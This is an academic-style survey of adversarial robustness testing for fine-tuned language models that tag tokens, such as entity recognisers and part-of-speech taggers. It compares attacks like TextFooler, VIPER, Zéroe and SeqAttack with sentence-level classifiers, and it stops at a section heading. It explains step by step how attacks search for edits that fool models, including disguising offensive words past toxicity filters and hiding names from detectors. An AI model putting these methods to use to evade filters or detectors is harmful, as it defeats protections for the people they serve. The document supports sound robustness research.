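# Testing the adversarial robustness of fine-tuned language models that label individual tokens

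## What changes when every token has a label

Token-level classification labels every token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The best-known case is named entity recognition (NER), which finds the names in a text and gives each a type, such as person or location. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Slot filling picks out the details of a request, such as the destination in a flight booking, and personal-data detectors mark the names, addresses and numbers that a company may want to remove from a document. Sentence-level classification instead gives one label to a whole sentence, sentence pair or short text, for example marking a film review as positive or negative, or an email as spam or not spam.

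For both kinds of task, engineers commonly fine-tune a pre-trained language model by training it further on labelled examples of the task. Fine-tuned models do well on ordinary test data but often much worse on text that someone has altered slightly to cause errors. A model's adversarial robustness is how well it performs under such changes. Researchers developed most of the methods for measuring robustness on sentence-level tasks, and these methods need considerable changes before they can give meaningful results for a token-level classifier, or tagger.

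### One output per sentence, one output per token

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set out a design that is still common. BERT is an encoder: it turns a sequence of tokens into a sequence of vectors, one per token, and each vector depends on the words to its left and to its right. For a sentence-level task, Devlin and colleagues put a special classification token in front of the text, take the final vector $C$ at that position, and add a single layer of weights $W$ with one row for each possible label. The label probabilities are

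$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^\top).$$

For a token-level task, the output layer instead takes each token's final vector $T_i$ and computes $p_i = \mathrm{softmax}(T_iW^\top)$, so a ten-token sentence gives ten distributions over labels. In both cases, fine-tuning adjusts the encoder's weights as well as those of the new layer.

A sentence classifier has a bottleneck because it predicts its label from a single vector, that of the classification token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that this vector discards useful information held in the other tokens' vectors. A tagger predicts each token's label from that token's own vector, so damage to the vector directly affects the label.

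For NER the labels are usually BIO tags. A B tag marks the first token of a name, an I tag marks a token further inside it, and O marks everything outside. Here is a ten-token sentence with two entities:

| Token | Maria | Lopez | flew | from | Oslo | to | visit | her | sister | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | B-PER | I-PER | O | O | B-LOC | O | O | O | O | O |

B tags separate adjacent names of the same type, which a scheme with only I and O would merge. Younes (2025), in *DeformAr*, a doctoral thesis comparing Arabic and English NER, notes that two variants of the scheme share the same name. In the older variant, used in the original data for CoNLL-2003, a standard NER benchmark, a B tag appears only where one name directly follows another of the same type. In the newer variant, which most current toolkits expect, every name starts with a B tag, as in the table.

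BERT splits rarer words into pieces, so "Lopez" might reach the encoder as two tokens. Devlin and colleagues predict a word's label from its first piece only. They also omit the conditional random field (CRF), an output layer that scores whole label sequences rather than each label alone, and their larger model still reached an F1 of 92.8 on CoNLL-2003. *OpenNER 1.0* (2024), a collection of NER datasets in more than 50 languages, trains its baseline models the same way. Both choices matter under attack. One misspelled letter can change where the tokenizer splits a word, and the label then comes from a different piece. Without a CRF, a model can also predict an I tag straight after an O, which is not a legal sequence. A CRF learns which tags tend to follow which, so it makes fewer of these errors.

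### Adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that fools the model and also satisfies a set of linguistic constraints. For a correctly predicted input $x$ and an altered version $x_{adv}$, a goal function $G(F, x_{adv})$ is true when the model $F$ has failed in the way the attacker wanted, and constraints $C_1, \dots, C_n$ each compare $x_{adv}$ with $x$. The paper sorts the constraints into four families: the meaning stays the same, the grammar stays intact, only a limited number of characters change, and a reader does not suspect tampering. Without constraints the attack is trivial, since anyone can change a sentiment classifier's answer by rewriting a positive review as a negative one.

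The model under attack is called the victim model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its weights, and can compute gradients, which show how the model's error changes with each part of the input. HotFlip, which *Evasion Attacks* (2026) gives as the early example for text, uses gradients to pick character and word changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send in text and see the output, usually the predicted label with a confidence score. An attack is targeted if it aims for a particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

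Attacks also differ in the size of what they change. Character-level changes swap, delete or insert letters. Word-level changes replace, insert or remove words, and sentence-level changes rewrite the whole thing, for instance as a paraphrase. (The last term has nothing to do with sentence-level classification. One can paraphrase a tagger's input or misspell a sentiment classifier's.)

### TextFooler, step by step

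*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box, word-level attack on sentence-level classifiers. Later work on taggers often borrows from it. The attack starts with a text $X$ whose label $Y$ the model predicts correctly.

1. **Rank the words.** Delete each word $w_i$ in turn and measure how far the model's score for the correct label falls: $I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$. If the deletion alone flips the prediction, add the rise in the new label's score. Then drop stop words such as "the" and "when".
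2. **Find substitutes.** For the top-ranked word, collect up to 50 nearest neighbours in a word-embedding space built for synonyms, with cosine similarity above 0.7. Keep those with the same part of speech.
3. **Filter by similarity.** Put each candidate into the sentence and compare the result with the source text, using a model that turns whole sentences into vectors. Discard candidates that fall below a threshold.
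4. **Query the victim.** If any surviving candidate flips the label, stop, and return the flipping candidate closest in meaning to the original. If none does, keep the substitute that lowers the correct label's score most and move to the next word in the ranking. If the words run out, the attack has failed on this text.

The attack cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy on a set of movie reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing 16.7% of the words and sending 166 queries per review on average. Much of the drop came from choosing words by rank. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

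Whether those altered reviews are fair tests depends on what one asks the judges. Jin and colleagues had people label original and altered texts, and the labels agreed for 92% of the movie reviews (attacked through an older recurrent network) and 85% of the sentence pairs in an entailment task. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers likewise found that TextFooler kept the sentiment in up to 93% of cases. Morris and colleagues asked a stricter question, whether the changes preserved the meaning. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". When they tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgment and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate dropped by more than 70 percentage points.

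I don't see these results as being in conflict.

A review's sentiment label can stay correct even when a word substitution changes the meaning. In one altered review, "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd English and means something different, but most readers would still take it as praise. BIO tags also tolerate some changes to the text, but fewer and of a different kind.

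### Where the procedure breaks down for a tagger

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a toolkit that splits any text attack into four parts: a goal function, a transformation that proposes changes, constraints, and a search method. It rebuilds 16 published attacks this way. Most of their goals concern a classification or entailment label, a few concern translation and similar output, and none concerns a sequence of tags. *SeqAttack* (Simoncini and Spanakis, 2021) reports the same gap in the toolkits of the time, so it adds a goal function that averages over the entity tokens in a sentence.

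An attack on a tagger needs a new definition of success because the tagger outputs a label for every token. In the sentence about Maria Lopez, an attacker could count a wrong tag on any of the ten tokens as success, or only a wrong tag on one of the three entity tokens, or only the loss of a whole name. These are different attacks with different success rates. TextFooler's ranking step also has to change. Its importance score tracks one label $Y$ for the whole text, so with a tagger the attacker has to choose which token's label to track. If the attacker chooses "Oslo", deleting that word to measure its importance also deletes the output whose score the attacker wanted to measure.

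An attack must also preserve labels, meaning that the correct labels must stay correct after the edit or be properly updated. An attack on a tagger has to do this at every position, rather than for a single sentence-level label. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, regard this as the special difficulty of the field. They argue that small edits rarely change a text's true class but may well change its true structure. If the structure changes, the attacker no longer knows the right answer and cannot tell an error from a correct response to a new sentence.

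Replacing a word can also change a sentence-level label, so the difference is one of degree. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise describes a kid in a red hat running. The hypothesis "a kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not.

Similarity of meaning is a poor guide to whether an edit keeps the labels correct, a problem that does seem specific to NER. Replacing "Oslo" with "Lima" changes which journey a sentence describes but leaves every tag correct. Replacing "sister" with "Anna" barely changes the meaning, yet the correct tag at that position goes from O to B-PER. A model that tags "Anna" as a person is then correct, but a test that kept the old labels would count it as fooled. TextFooler's similarity filter would tend to reject the city swap and accept the edit that changes the correct label.

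Creating extra training data by editing sentences runs into the same problem, because the edited text also needs correct labels. *MELM* (2021) calls it token-label misalignment. *Investigation on Data Adaptation Techniques for Neural Named Entity Recognition* (2021) describes two ways it can happen when a language model fills in masked words. The model may replace a name with a name of another type, or it may replace a context word with a name that then keeps the old word's O label.

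When an edit changes the number of tokens, every later tag has to move with its word. If "flew" is deleted but its O tag is not, "Oslo" gets the tag of "from". Dai and Adel (2020), in *An Analysis of Simple Data Augmentation for Named Entity Recognition*, give a rule for replacing a word with a synonym of several words. If the replaced word had a B tag, the first new word gets B and the rest get I; if it had an I tag, all the new words get I. When they replace the one-word medical problem "headache" with "neuropathic pain syndrome", B becomes B, I, I. For insertions, Simoncini and Spanakis tag the new word O and adjust the neighbouring tags if it splits a name. This keeps the tag sequence valid, but the O can be wrong. If "Elena" is inserted into "Maria Lopez", for example, its correct tag is I-PER. Paraphrases are harder still, because the words move around. *MELM* notes that a related method,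 translating a sentence into another language and back, depends on word-alignment tools to carry the labels across, and that these tools often make mistakes.

Correct tags alone don't make a good test sentence. One of Dai and Adel's methods replaces each chosen word with a random training word that has the same tag. This always preserves the tag sequence, but it can turn "She did not complain" into "L. One not complain".

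*MELM* lists the two usual ways to edit a sentence while keeping its labels correct. One is to swap a name for another of the same class. The other is to leave the names alone and edit only the context words, those outside the entity under test, as synonym attacks on entity context do. Context edits show how far the model relies on the words around a name. Edits to the labelled word show how far it relies on the name's spelling or on the name having appeared in its training data, and they change the token whose label the test scores. A success rate that combines both kinds of edit is hard to interpret because they test different things.

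### How much one wrong tag costs

NER papers mostly report entity-level F1. A predicted entity counts as correct only if its type and both its boundaries are right. Precision is the share of predicted entities that are correct, recall is the share of true entities that the model found, and F1 is their harmonic mean. With $TP$ correct entities, $FP$ spurious ones and $FN$ missed ones,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

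Suppose an attack makes the model tag "Lopez" as O and leaves the other nine tags correct. Token accuracy is 90%, but the model now predicts the entity "Maria" instead of "Maria Lopez". That counts as one spurious entity and one missed entity, with "Oslo" the only correct one, so precision, recall and F1 are all 50%.

The 50% belongs to this particular error. Other single wrong tags in the same sentence, all with 90% token accuracy, give other values:

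| The one wrong tag | Entities the scorer finds | Correct / spurious / missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lopez" as O | Maria, Oslo | 1 / 1 / 1 | 50% |
| "Lopez" as B-PER | Maria, Lopez, Oslo | 1 / 2 / 1 | 40% |
| "sister" as B-PER | Maria Lopez, sister, Oslo | 2 / 1 / 0 | 80% |
| "Maria" as O, scorer repairs the stray I-PER | Lopez, Oslo | 1 / 1 / 1 | 50% |
| "Maria" as O, scorer discards the stray I-PER | Oslo | 1 / 0 / 1 | 67% |

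The last two rows describe the same model output. With "Maria" tagged O, the I-PER on "Lopez" has no beginning, and scoring programs differ in how they treat such fragments. Younes describes the two main policies. The script from the CoNLL-2003 competition changes the stray I to a B, while strict scorers discard the fragment. Discarding raises the model's score here, but lowers it when the model found the whole name and only wrote I instead of B at the start. *Diffusion-MF* (2026), a recent sequence-labelling paper, also ignores incomplete fragments. Since attacks may well produce more illegal sequences than clean text does, a robustness figure can depend on a scorer setting that many papers don't report.

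Token accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a model that tags every token O gets 70% of the tokens in this sentence right without finding any names.

Attack success rates have a similar problem with units. For a sentence-level classifier the rate is the share of attacked texts on which the attack causes an error, usually counting only texts that the model got right beforehand. For a tagger, the attacked item could be a token, an entity or a sentence. Say a sentence has three entities and an attack makes each fail with probability 0.2, independently. The chance that at least one fails is

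$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488.$$

If an attack succeeds on 20% of entities, and each sentence has three entities that fail independently, it will cause at least one failure in 48.8% of sentences. With ten entities per sentence, that figure would be 89.3%. But the entities in a sentence share one set of edits, so their failures are probably not independent. With three entities, the rate per sentence would be 20% if they always failed together and 60% if no two ever did. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires knowing how many entities each sentence has and how often they fail together.

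Han and colleagues report error rates per word and per sentence for an attack on a dependency parser, a model that links each word to the word it depends on. The parser gives one output per word, but that output is not a tag from a fixed list. It got 24.1% of words wrong in the attacked text, and 89.0% of sentences had at least one error. On the unaltered text, the figures were already 4.6% and 40.7%. A good part of the 89.0% therefore comes from the parser's ordinary errors, because a single wrong word makes a sentence count as wrong, and the sentence figure means little without the clean baseline. The correct answers in this comparison came from two other parsers, on sentences where those two agreed. When people checked 50 of the attacked sentences by hand, the error rates were lower, at 18.3% of words and 72% of sentences.

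### Attacking each model afresh, or altering the text once

TextFooler is a model-specific attack. It searches for damaging changes separately for each victim model, so each model gets its own set of altered texts. The alternative is a fixed perturbed test set, which is made once and used for every model.

Attacking a model directly and testing it on examples that fooled another model can give very different results. Jin and colleagues altered film reviews from a larger collection and gave the ones that fooled BERT to the recurrent network, which classified 85.1% of them correctly. The examples transferred better on the entailment task, where a second model, ESIM, got 54.6% of BERT's failures right. A model-specific attack therefore comes closer to the model's worst case, while examples borrowed from another model can make a fragile model seem robust.

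Running a fresh search against each model makes models harder to compare, because each model faces different sentences and the share of invalid edits may also differ. The outcome also depends on the attack's settings. TextFooler's paper reported a higher success rate than an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm, but Morris and colleagues traced the difference to TextFooler's looser constraints. Under the same constraints, the older search method succeeded more often. A fixed set of sentences avoids these problems and lets people check every label just once, which is especially useful when each sentence has ten labels.

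The well-known fixed set of adversarial examples for language models is AdvGLUE. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built it in *Adversarial GLUE* from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. They ran automatic attacks, including TextFooler, against three stand-in models (BERT, RoBERTa and a RoBERTa ensemble) and kept only examples that fooled all three. Five annotators then labeled each remaining example, and it stayed in if at least four chose the original label. Wang and colleagues added examples that people had written or built from templates, then kept most of the collection as a hidden test set of 4,978 items.

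Filtering removed about 90% of the machine-made examples. The automatic stage removed about 60 to 80%, because they failed to fool the other models or changed too many words. Human review then removed about half or more of the rest, because annotators disagreed or the label had changed. This breakdown supports a weaker claim than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that most attacks produce invalid or ambiguous text. It is still a poor result for the attacks, and a reason to distrust success rates that nobody has checked by hand.

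Models score much lower on AdvGLUE than on GLUE. BERT's larger version drops from an average of 85.8 to 33.7, and DeBERTa, the best model tested, drops from 92.7 to 60.9. ELECTRA beats RoBERTa on the clean tasks (93.2 against 91.4) but loses to it on the altered ones (41.7 against 50.2), so clean accuracy did not determine the ranking. The scores are somewhat biased because every machine-made example was chosen for fooling BERT and RoBERTa. This helps explain how BERT could score below random guessing, and it makes the absolute scores a poor guide to error rates on text that wasn't selected this way. ELECTRA's result still suggests that the weaknesses extend beyond the models used to select the examples.

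AdvGLUE has five tasks, covering sentiment, duplicate questions, and three forms of inference between two pieces of text. Each task assigns one label to a sentence or a pair, so a model's AdvGLUE score doesn't measure wrong boundaries, stray tags or missed names. Its successor, AdvGLUE++, has not filled this gap in practice. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which measures how compressing language models affects their robustness, uses it for sentiment, question pairs and inference.

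## The same misspellings against taggers and sentence classifiers: VIPER and Zéroe

Misspellings are convenient for comparing taggers with sentence classifiers because they usually leave every label correct. "Oslo" with an accent on one letter is still a location, and a film review full of typos is as favourable as before. Two early studies from the Technical University of Darmstadt applied the same misspellings to both kinds of task. Both damaged randomly chosen parts of the text, whereas TextFooler and the character-level attack DeepWordBug search for the edits that hurt a particular model most. The results of the two studies therefore describe typical rather than worst-case damage.

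### VIPER: letters replaced by look-alikes

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, built VIPER to imitate people who disguise insults with spellings such as "!d10t". For each character in a text, VIPER substitutes a look-alike with probability $p$. For the main results, it chose from up to 20 characters whose Unicode descriptions mention the same letter, such as "ē" or "ę" for "e". An easier version used one accented form of each letter. The disguised text remained readable to people, as six annotators who retyped sentences got at least 93% of the characters right on average, even at $p = 0.8$.

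The models were older than today's fine-tuned encoders and took their word vectors from a variant of ELMo, a language model that builds each word's vector from its characters and then adjusts it to the context. A recurrent network read the vectors and labelled each word for part-of-speech tagging and for chunking, which groups words into phrases, such as noun phrases, and marks them with BIO tags. For toxic comment classification, Eger and colleagues averaged each comment's word vectors and passed the average to a small network, which scored six categories, including insult and threat.

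With 40% of characters replaced, part-of-speech accuracy fell below 60% of its clean value, and two older taggers did no better. Chunking scores fell further. The toxicity classifier lost 30% of its clean score only at $p = 0.9$, while a model that converts spelling into pronunciation, and so labels single characters, lost 40% at $p = 0.1$. The smaller the unit a model had to label, the more its score seemed to fall. Eger and colleagues drew this conclusion cautiously, noting that the tasks' metrics have different lower bounds. The taggers and the toxicity classifier also had different networks on top of ELMo, which could explain part of the gap.

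### Zéroe: ten kinds of damage, one model

Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, removed that second problem by fine-tuning RoBERTa for every task. RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained for longer on more data. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging with 17 tags, toxic comment classification, and natural language inference (NLI), where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

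Zéroe has three attack levels: low ($p = 0.2$), medium ($p = 0.5$) and high ($p = 0.8$). The attack picks words in random order and damages each with probability $p$, stopping if it has damaged a share $p$ of the text. For some attacks, $p$ also sets how likely each character in a chosen word is to change, so a higher level damages more words and damages each one more.

Each cell in the table gives the scores at the low, medium and high levels. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

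| Attack | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | NLI accuracy (%) | Toxicity AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 90.4 | 0.93 |
| Phonetic: respell by sound | 90.6 / 89.1 / 89.0 | 87.4 / 84.8 / 82.8 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.91 |
| Truncate: cut the last letter | 88.6 / 77.4 / 75.1 | 79.8 / 72.9 / 72.0 | 0.90 / 0.84 / 0.83 |
| Segment: join neighbouring words | not tested | 86.1 / 77.5 / 69.1 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.91 |
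| Inner shuffle: keep first and last letter | 86.0 / 70.5 / 68.0 | 67.7 / 53.4 / 51.6 | 0.90 / 0.83 / 0.82 |
| Natural typos: errors from Wikipedia edits | 85.3 / 65.4 / 50.1 | 78.4 / 65.6 / 56.3 | 0.92 / 0.91 / 0.90 |
| Disemvowel: remove vowels | 85.2 / 61.5 / 44.7 | 72.2 / 51.6 / 41.0 | 0.91 / 0.86 / 0.79 |
| Keyboard typos: hit a neighbouring key | 85.1 / 62.4 / 41.0 | 76.9 / 60.2 / 44.2 | 0.92 / 0.88 / 0.84 |
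| Full shuffle: reorder all letters | 82.1 / 58.1 / 40.5 | 70.4 / 45.7 / 38.4 | 0.90 / 0.83 / 0.74 |
| Visual: insert look-alikes | 80.5 / 48.1 / 22.4 | 53.1 / 35.3 / 34.4 | 0.86 / 0.64 / 0.48 |
| Intrude: put symbols between letters | 81.4 / 46.9 / 18.2 | 76.0 / 52.3 / 34.7 | 0.91 / 0.85 / 0.66 |

Eger and Benz left segmentation out of the tagging test because a joined word has no proper tag. The rows are not directly comparable because truncation removes one letter per word, while the intruder attack can insert a symbol into every gap between letters. Across attacks, the loss grew roughly with the amount of text changed.

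### Accuracy, F1 and AUC on one scale

Both studies divide each damaged score by the clean score:

$$s^*(p) = \frac{s(p)}{s(0)}.$$

Here $s$ is accuracy for part-of-speech tagging and NLI, F1 for chunking and AUC for toxicity. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, still uses this scale and reports the quantity as a relative drop in accuracy.

Every task starts at 1 on this scale, but the floor differs by task. Eger and Benz put it at about 16% accuracy for part-of-speech tagging, 33% for NLI and an AUC of 0.5 for toxicity. Divided by the clean scores, these floors become 0.17, 0.37 and 0.54. A toxicity classifier reduced to guessing keeps more than half of its clean score, so VIPER's 30% loss on toxicity is worse than it looks. Because a clean AUC cannot exceed 1, that loss is at least 60% of the way to guessing.

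One remedy is to subtract the chance level $c$ first:

$$r(p) = \frac{s(p) - c}{s(0) - c}.$$

Applied to four of Zéroe's attacks at the medium level, this changes the order of the tasks:

| Attack, medium level | $s^*$: tagging / NLI / toxicity | $r$: tagging / NLI / toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | 0.65 / 0.67 / 0.95 | 0.58 / 0.47 / 0.88 |
| Inner shuffle | 0.73 / 0.59 / 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.35 / 0.77 |
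| Intrude | 0.49 / 0.58 / 0.91 | 0.38 / 0.34 / 0.81 |
| Visual | 0.50 / 0.39 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.33 |

On the corrected scale, NLI does worse than tagging under all four attacks. Toxicity classification does better than tagging under three of them but slightly worse under the visual attack, the kind VIPER used.

The order changes on an equally reasonable scale, the factor by which errors multiply. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) reported this factor alongside relative accuracy. By this measure, the tagger is more fragile than the NLI model under every attack both tasks faced. For example, natural typos at Zéroe's low level raise the tagger's error rate more than fourfold, from 3.4% to 14.7%, while the NLI error rate a little more than doubles, from 9.6% to 21.6%. The tagger's clean error rate was so low that a modest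 absolute loss multiplies it several times.

The metrics also measure different things, even after chance is subtracted. AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks comments. If damaging the text lowers the scores of toxic and harmless comments alike, the AUC may barely move while a filter with a fixed threshold misses many more insults. Chunking F1 tends to exaggerate the damage because, like entity-level F1, it normally gives no credit for a partly correct phrase. If each tag independently stays correct with probability 0.6, a three-word phrase stays correct with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$. Chunking scores could therefore fall faster than part-of-speech tagging scores in VIPER even if single tags were equally fragile in both tasks.

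Zéroe's RoBERTa baseline for toxicity was probably not as good as it could have been, which makes its relative losses look smaller. It scored 0.93 on clean comments, while versions trained on misspelled text scored 0.96 to 0.98 on the same comments.

### Can a sentence classifier read around the damage?

An obvious explanation for VIPER's ordering is that a tagger has to label every word, including the damaged ones, while a sentence classifier can rely on the words that are still intact.

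Suppose an attack ruins each word independently with probability $q$, so a given word stays intact with probability $1-q$. If any one of $k$ words is enough to settle a sentence's label, the chance that at least one stays intact is $1-q^k$. If the label depends on all $k$ words, the chance that they all stay intact is $(1-q)^k$. With $q = 0.2$ and $k = 3$, the chance is 80% for a given word, 99.2% for at least one of the three, and 51.2% for all three. Redundancy therefore protects a sentence classifier only if the words can substitute for each other. A classifier that needs all of them is more vulnerable than a tagger that relies on one word.

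The answer in NLI often depends on several words together, and a single noun can decide it, as with "kid" and "girl" in Jin and colleagues' example. Zéroe's results fit this. At the low attack level, NLI lost more percentage points than tagging under seven of the nine attacks applied to both. The visual attack cut NLI accuracy from 90% to 53% even though it left at least 80% of words unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that sentence classifiers can generally rely on the undamaged words.

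The explanation leads to a more precise prediction for the tagger. If RoBERTa tagged every attacked word wrongly and the others as well as usual, its accuracy at the three levels would be about 77%, 48% and 19%. Its accuracy under both the visual and intruder attacks was within about four points of these figures. But the match is partly a coincidence, because not every chosen word changes. At the low visual level, each letter changes with probability 0.2, so a five-letter word stays intact about one time in three. The intruder attack also skips words of one or two letters. The tagger must therefore have mislabelled some intact words too, probably because their vectors depend on damaged neighbours. Under milder attacks, it tagged many attacked words correctly. With up to 80% of words respelled by sound, its accuracy was still 89%, although Eger and Benz note that many of the respellings were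 identical to the original word.

Toxicity seems the best case for redundancy, but VIPER's results don't fit the simple version, in which the classifier relies on the words left intact. A five-letter word stays intact with probability $0.6^5$, or about 8%, at $p = 0.4$, and with probability one in 100,000 at $p = 0.9$. The classifier still did well above chance for most of this range, with hardly any intact words to use. It may instead have combined weak signals from many damaged words, since averaging their vectors cancels some of the noise.

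The cues in a toxic comment are also less redundant than the average score suggests. Eger and colleagues added up the classifier's six category scores for each comment. For one short insult, disguising the offensive word cut the total from 3.29 to 0.11. Changing the word "he" in another comment had little effect. At $p = 0.1$, VIPER lowered the total for 24.1% of toxic comments, and in 55% of those cases it had changed at least one word from a list of 20 offensive terms. A person trying to get past a filter would disguise the few words that matter, which random damage often misses.

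Longer text can help or hurt the classifier. A long comment can repeat an insult, which gives the classifier another chance to detect it. But look-alike characters and inserted symbols make RoBERTa's tokenizer split words into many more pieces, and Eger and Benz suspect that some inputs then exceeded the model's maximum length and lost their endings. That would affect long comments more than single sentences. Eger and Benz also suggest that toxic comments already contain many typos and joined words, so the classifier was trained on similar errors.

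The clearest support for redundancy comes from a defence in which Eger and Benz retrained RoBERTa on a mixture of all the attacks except the one being tested. Performance, as a percentage of the clean score, rose by an average of 4 points for tagging, 10 for NLI and 9 for toxicity. The gap was widest for the intruder attack at the high level, where accuracy rose from 35% to 61% for NLI but only from 18% to 19% for tagging. Training on other attacks seems to have helped the NLI model use what was still readable, while the tagger still could not interpret the attacked words. The amount of data may also have mattered, since the NLI model had 550,000 training examples and the tagger had 13,000. When Eger and Benz trained on the intruder attack itself, both models reached about 81%, so the damaged words still contained enough information to predict most tags.

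### Later evidence

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because ELMo dates from 2018 and RoBERTa from 2019. Later comparisons, including FLUKE, which applies one set of edits to four tasks, have not produced a simple ranking of tagging and sentence classification by robustness.

Some studies found tagging more robust than sentence classification. Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022), in *Language Modelling with Pixels*, tested most of Zéroe's attacks on BERT and on PIXEL, a model that reads text as an image, and added the same noise during fine-tuning. Most attacks then had little effect on part-of-speech tagging, while NLI suffered in both models. These results came from single training runs. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, made at most one character-level edit per text. A fine-tuned BERT lost 12.2 points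 on NER, 15.8 on question classification and 17.4 on sentiment, and the order was the same for RoBERTa and XLNet. However, one edit changes a larger share of a short question than of a long news sentence, so the tasks were not perturbed equally.

*Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025) found the opposite when it tested proprietary large language models through prompts. Noise cut NER F1 from 0.64 to 0.19 but NLI accuracy only from 73% to 64%. This gap is too wide to be explained by the tasks' different chance levels. Cleaning the text brought F1 back only to 0.37 because it did not fully restore word boundaries, which NER needs and NLI can often do without.

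The information a task requires from each word may matter more than whether it labels tokens or sentences. Náplava and colleagues found large differences among tasks that give an output for every word. On Czech text with the errors of second-language learners, a model that produces dictionary forms made 20 times as many errors as on clean text, and a part-of-speech tagger made 8 times as many. The dictionary-form model has to recover the exact spelling, while the tagger needs only the word class. Tasks with a single answer per text also differ. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), the Qwen models' NLI accuracy barely changed with 10% typos, but their accuracy on maths problems fell from about 40% to 27% with 70% typos.

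Recent work also attributes much of the damage to tokenization, which affects both kinds of task. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that changing one character, and with it how the tokenizer splits the word, disturbs the token sequence far more than deleting the word. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, measured the effect on two sentence-level tasks. At a typo rate of 40%, BERT's inputs grew by about 30%, and it lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy on sentiment and 23.7% on NLI. PIXEL, which has no tokenizer, lost 3.5% and 7.2%. Rust and colleagues had earlier found the same contrast in tagging, using look-alike characters. BERT's part-of-speech accuracy dropped to 38%, while PIXEL's stayed above 92%.

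## Moving sentence-classification attacks to entity recognition: SeqAttack

Random misspellings show how a tagger handles ordinary typing errors, but finding out how badly it can fail requires a search for the most harmful edits. Simoncini and Spanakis adapted four attacks on sentence-level classifiers and ran them against a BERT model fine-tuned for NER. Their library, SeqAttack, extends TextAttack and keeps its division into a goal function, constraints, transformations and a search method. The goal function is new, while the transformations and search methods are mostly reused. The added constraints are meant to ensure that the original tags are still correct after the text is edited.

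### A score for a whole sentence of tags

Against a classifier, TextAttack's search usually tries to raise $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. SeqAttack averages a similar quantity over the entity tokens of a sentence. Write $t_i$ for the correct tag of token $i$, $\hat{t}_i$ for the predicted tag, $p_i$ for the probability the model gives to the correct tag, and $E$ for the number of entity tokens. The score of a sentence $x$ is

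$$S(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_i g_i, \qquad g_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t_i = \text{O} \\ 1-p_i & \text{if } t_i \neq \text{O and } \hat{t}_i = t_i \\ 1 & \text{if } t_i \neq \text{O and } \hat{t}_i \neq t_i \end{cases}$$

$S$ covers all the entity tokens at once, so the search no longer needs a single token's label to track. A word's importance becomes how much $S$ rises when the attack hides that word. Unlike TextFooler, which deletes the word, DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack replace it with a placeholder, so the model still has an output at that position to measure.

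Suppose that in "Maria Lopez flew from Oslo to visit her sister." the model gives the correct tags of "Maria", "Lopez" and "Oslo" probabilities of 0.98, 0.94 and 0.85. Then $S = (0.02 + 0.06 + 0.15)/3 \approx 0.08$. The table shows how the score changes when one prediction changes and the rest stay the same. The F1 column assumes a scorer that repairs a stray I tag.

| What the model now predicts | $S$ | $S$, strict variant | Entity-level F1 |
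|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as before | 0.08 | 0.08 | 100% |
| "Oslo" still B-LOC, with probability 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 100% |
| "Oslo" as B-ORG | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% |
| "Oslo" as I-LOC | 0.36 | 0.03 | 100% |
| "Lopez" as B-PER | 0.39 | 0.06 | 40% |
| "sister" as B-PER | 0.08 | 0.08 | 80% |

The strict variant gives no score to a flip between the B and I tags of the same type. In an example from Simoncini and Spanakis, changing two numbers in a sentence flipped the tag on "Caen" from B-ORG to I-ORG. Many scorers would still extract the whole name, so it makes sense not to count this flip as a successful attack. But the strict variant also ignores the flip on "Lopez", which splits one person into two and lowers F1 more than any other error in the table.

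Neither variant counts an invented entity, like "sister" in the last row, toward the attack's success. Simoncini and Spanakis justify this by saying that the CoNLL-2003 metrics consider only the true entities. That is true of recall, but not of precision and therefore not of F1.

TextAttack itself later gained an NER goal that works differently. It adds up the model's confidence in all predicted entities of one chosen type, such as persons, and the attacker tries to lower the total. This suits someone who wants to hide names from a detector. The goal doesn't use the correct tags, so a lower total doesn't necessarily mean that the model made an error.

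### Four attacks and the words they may touch

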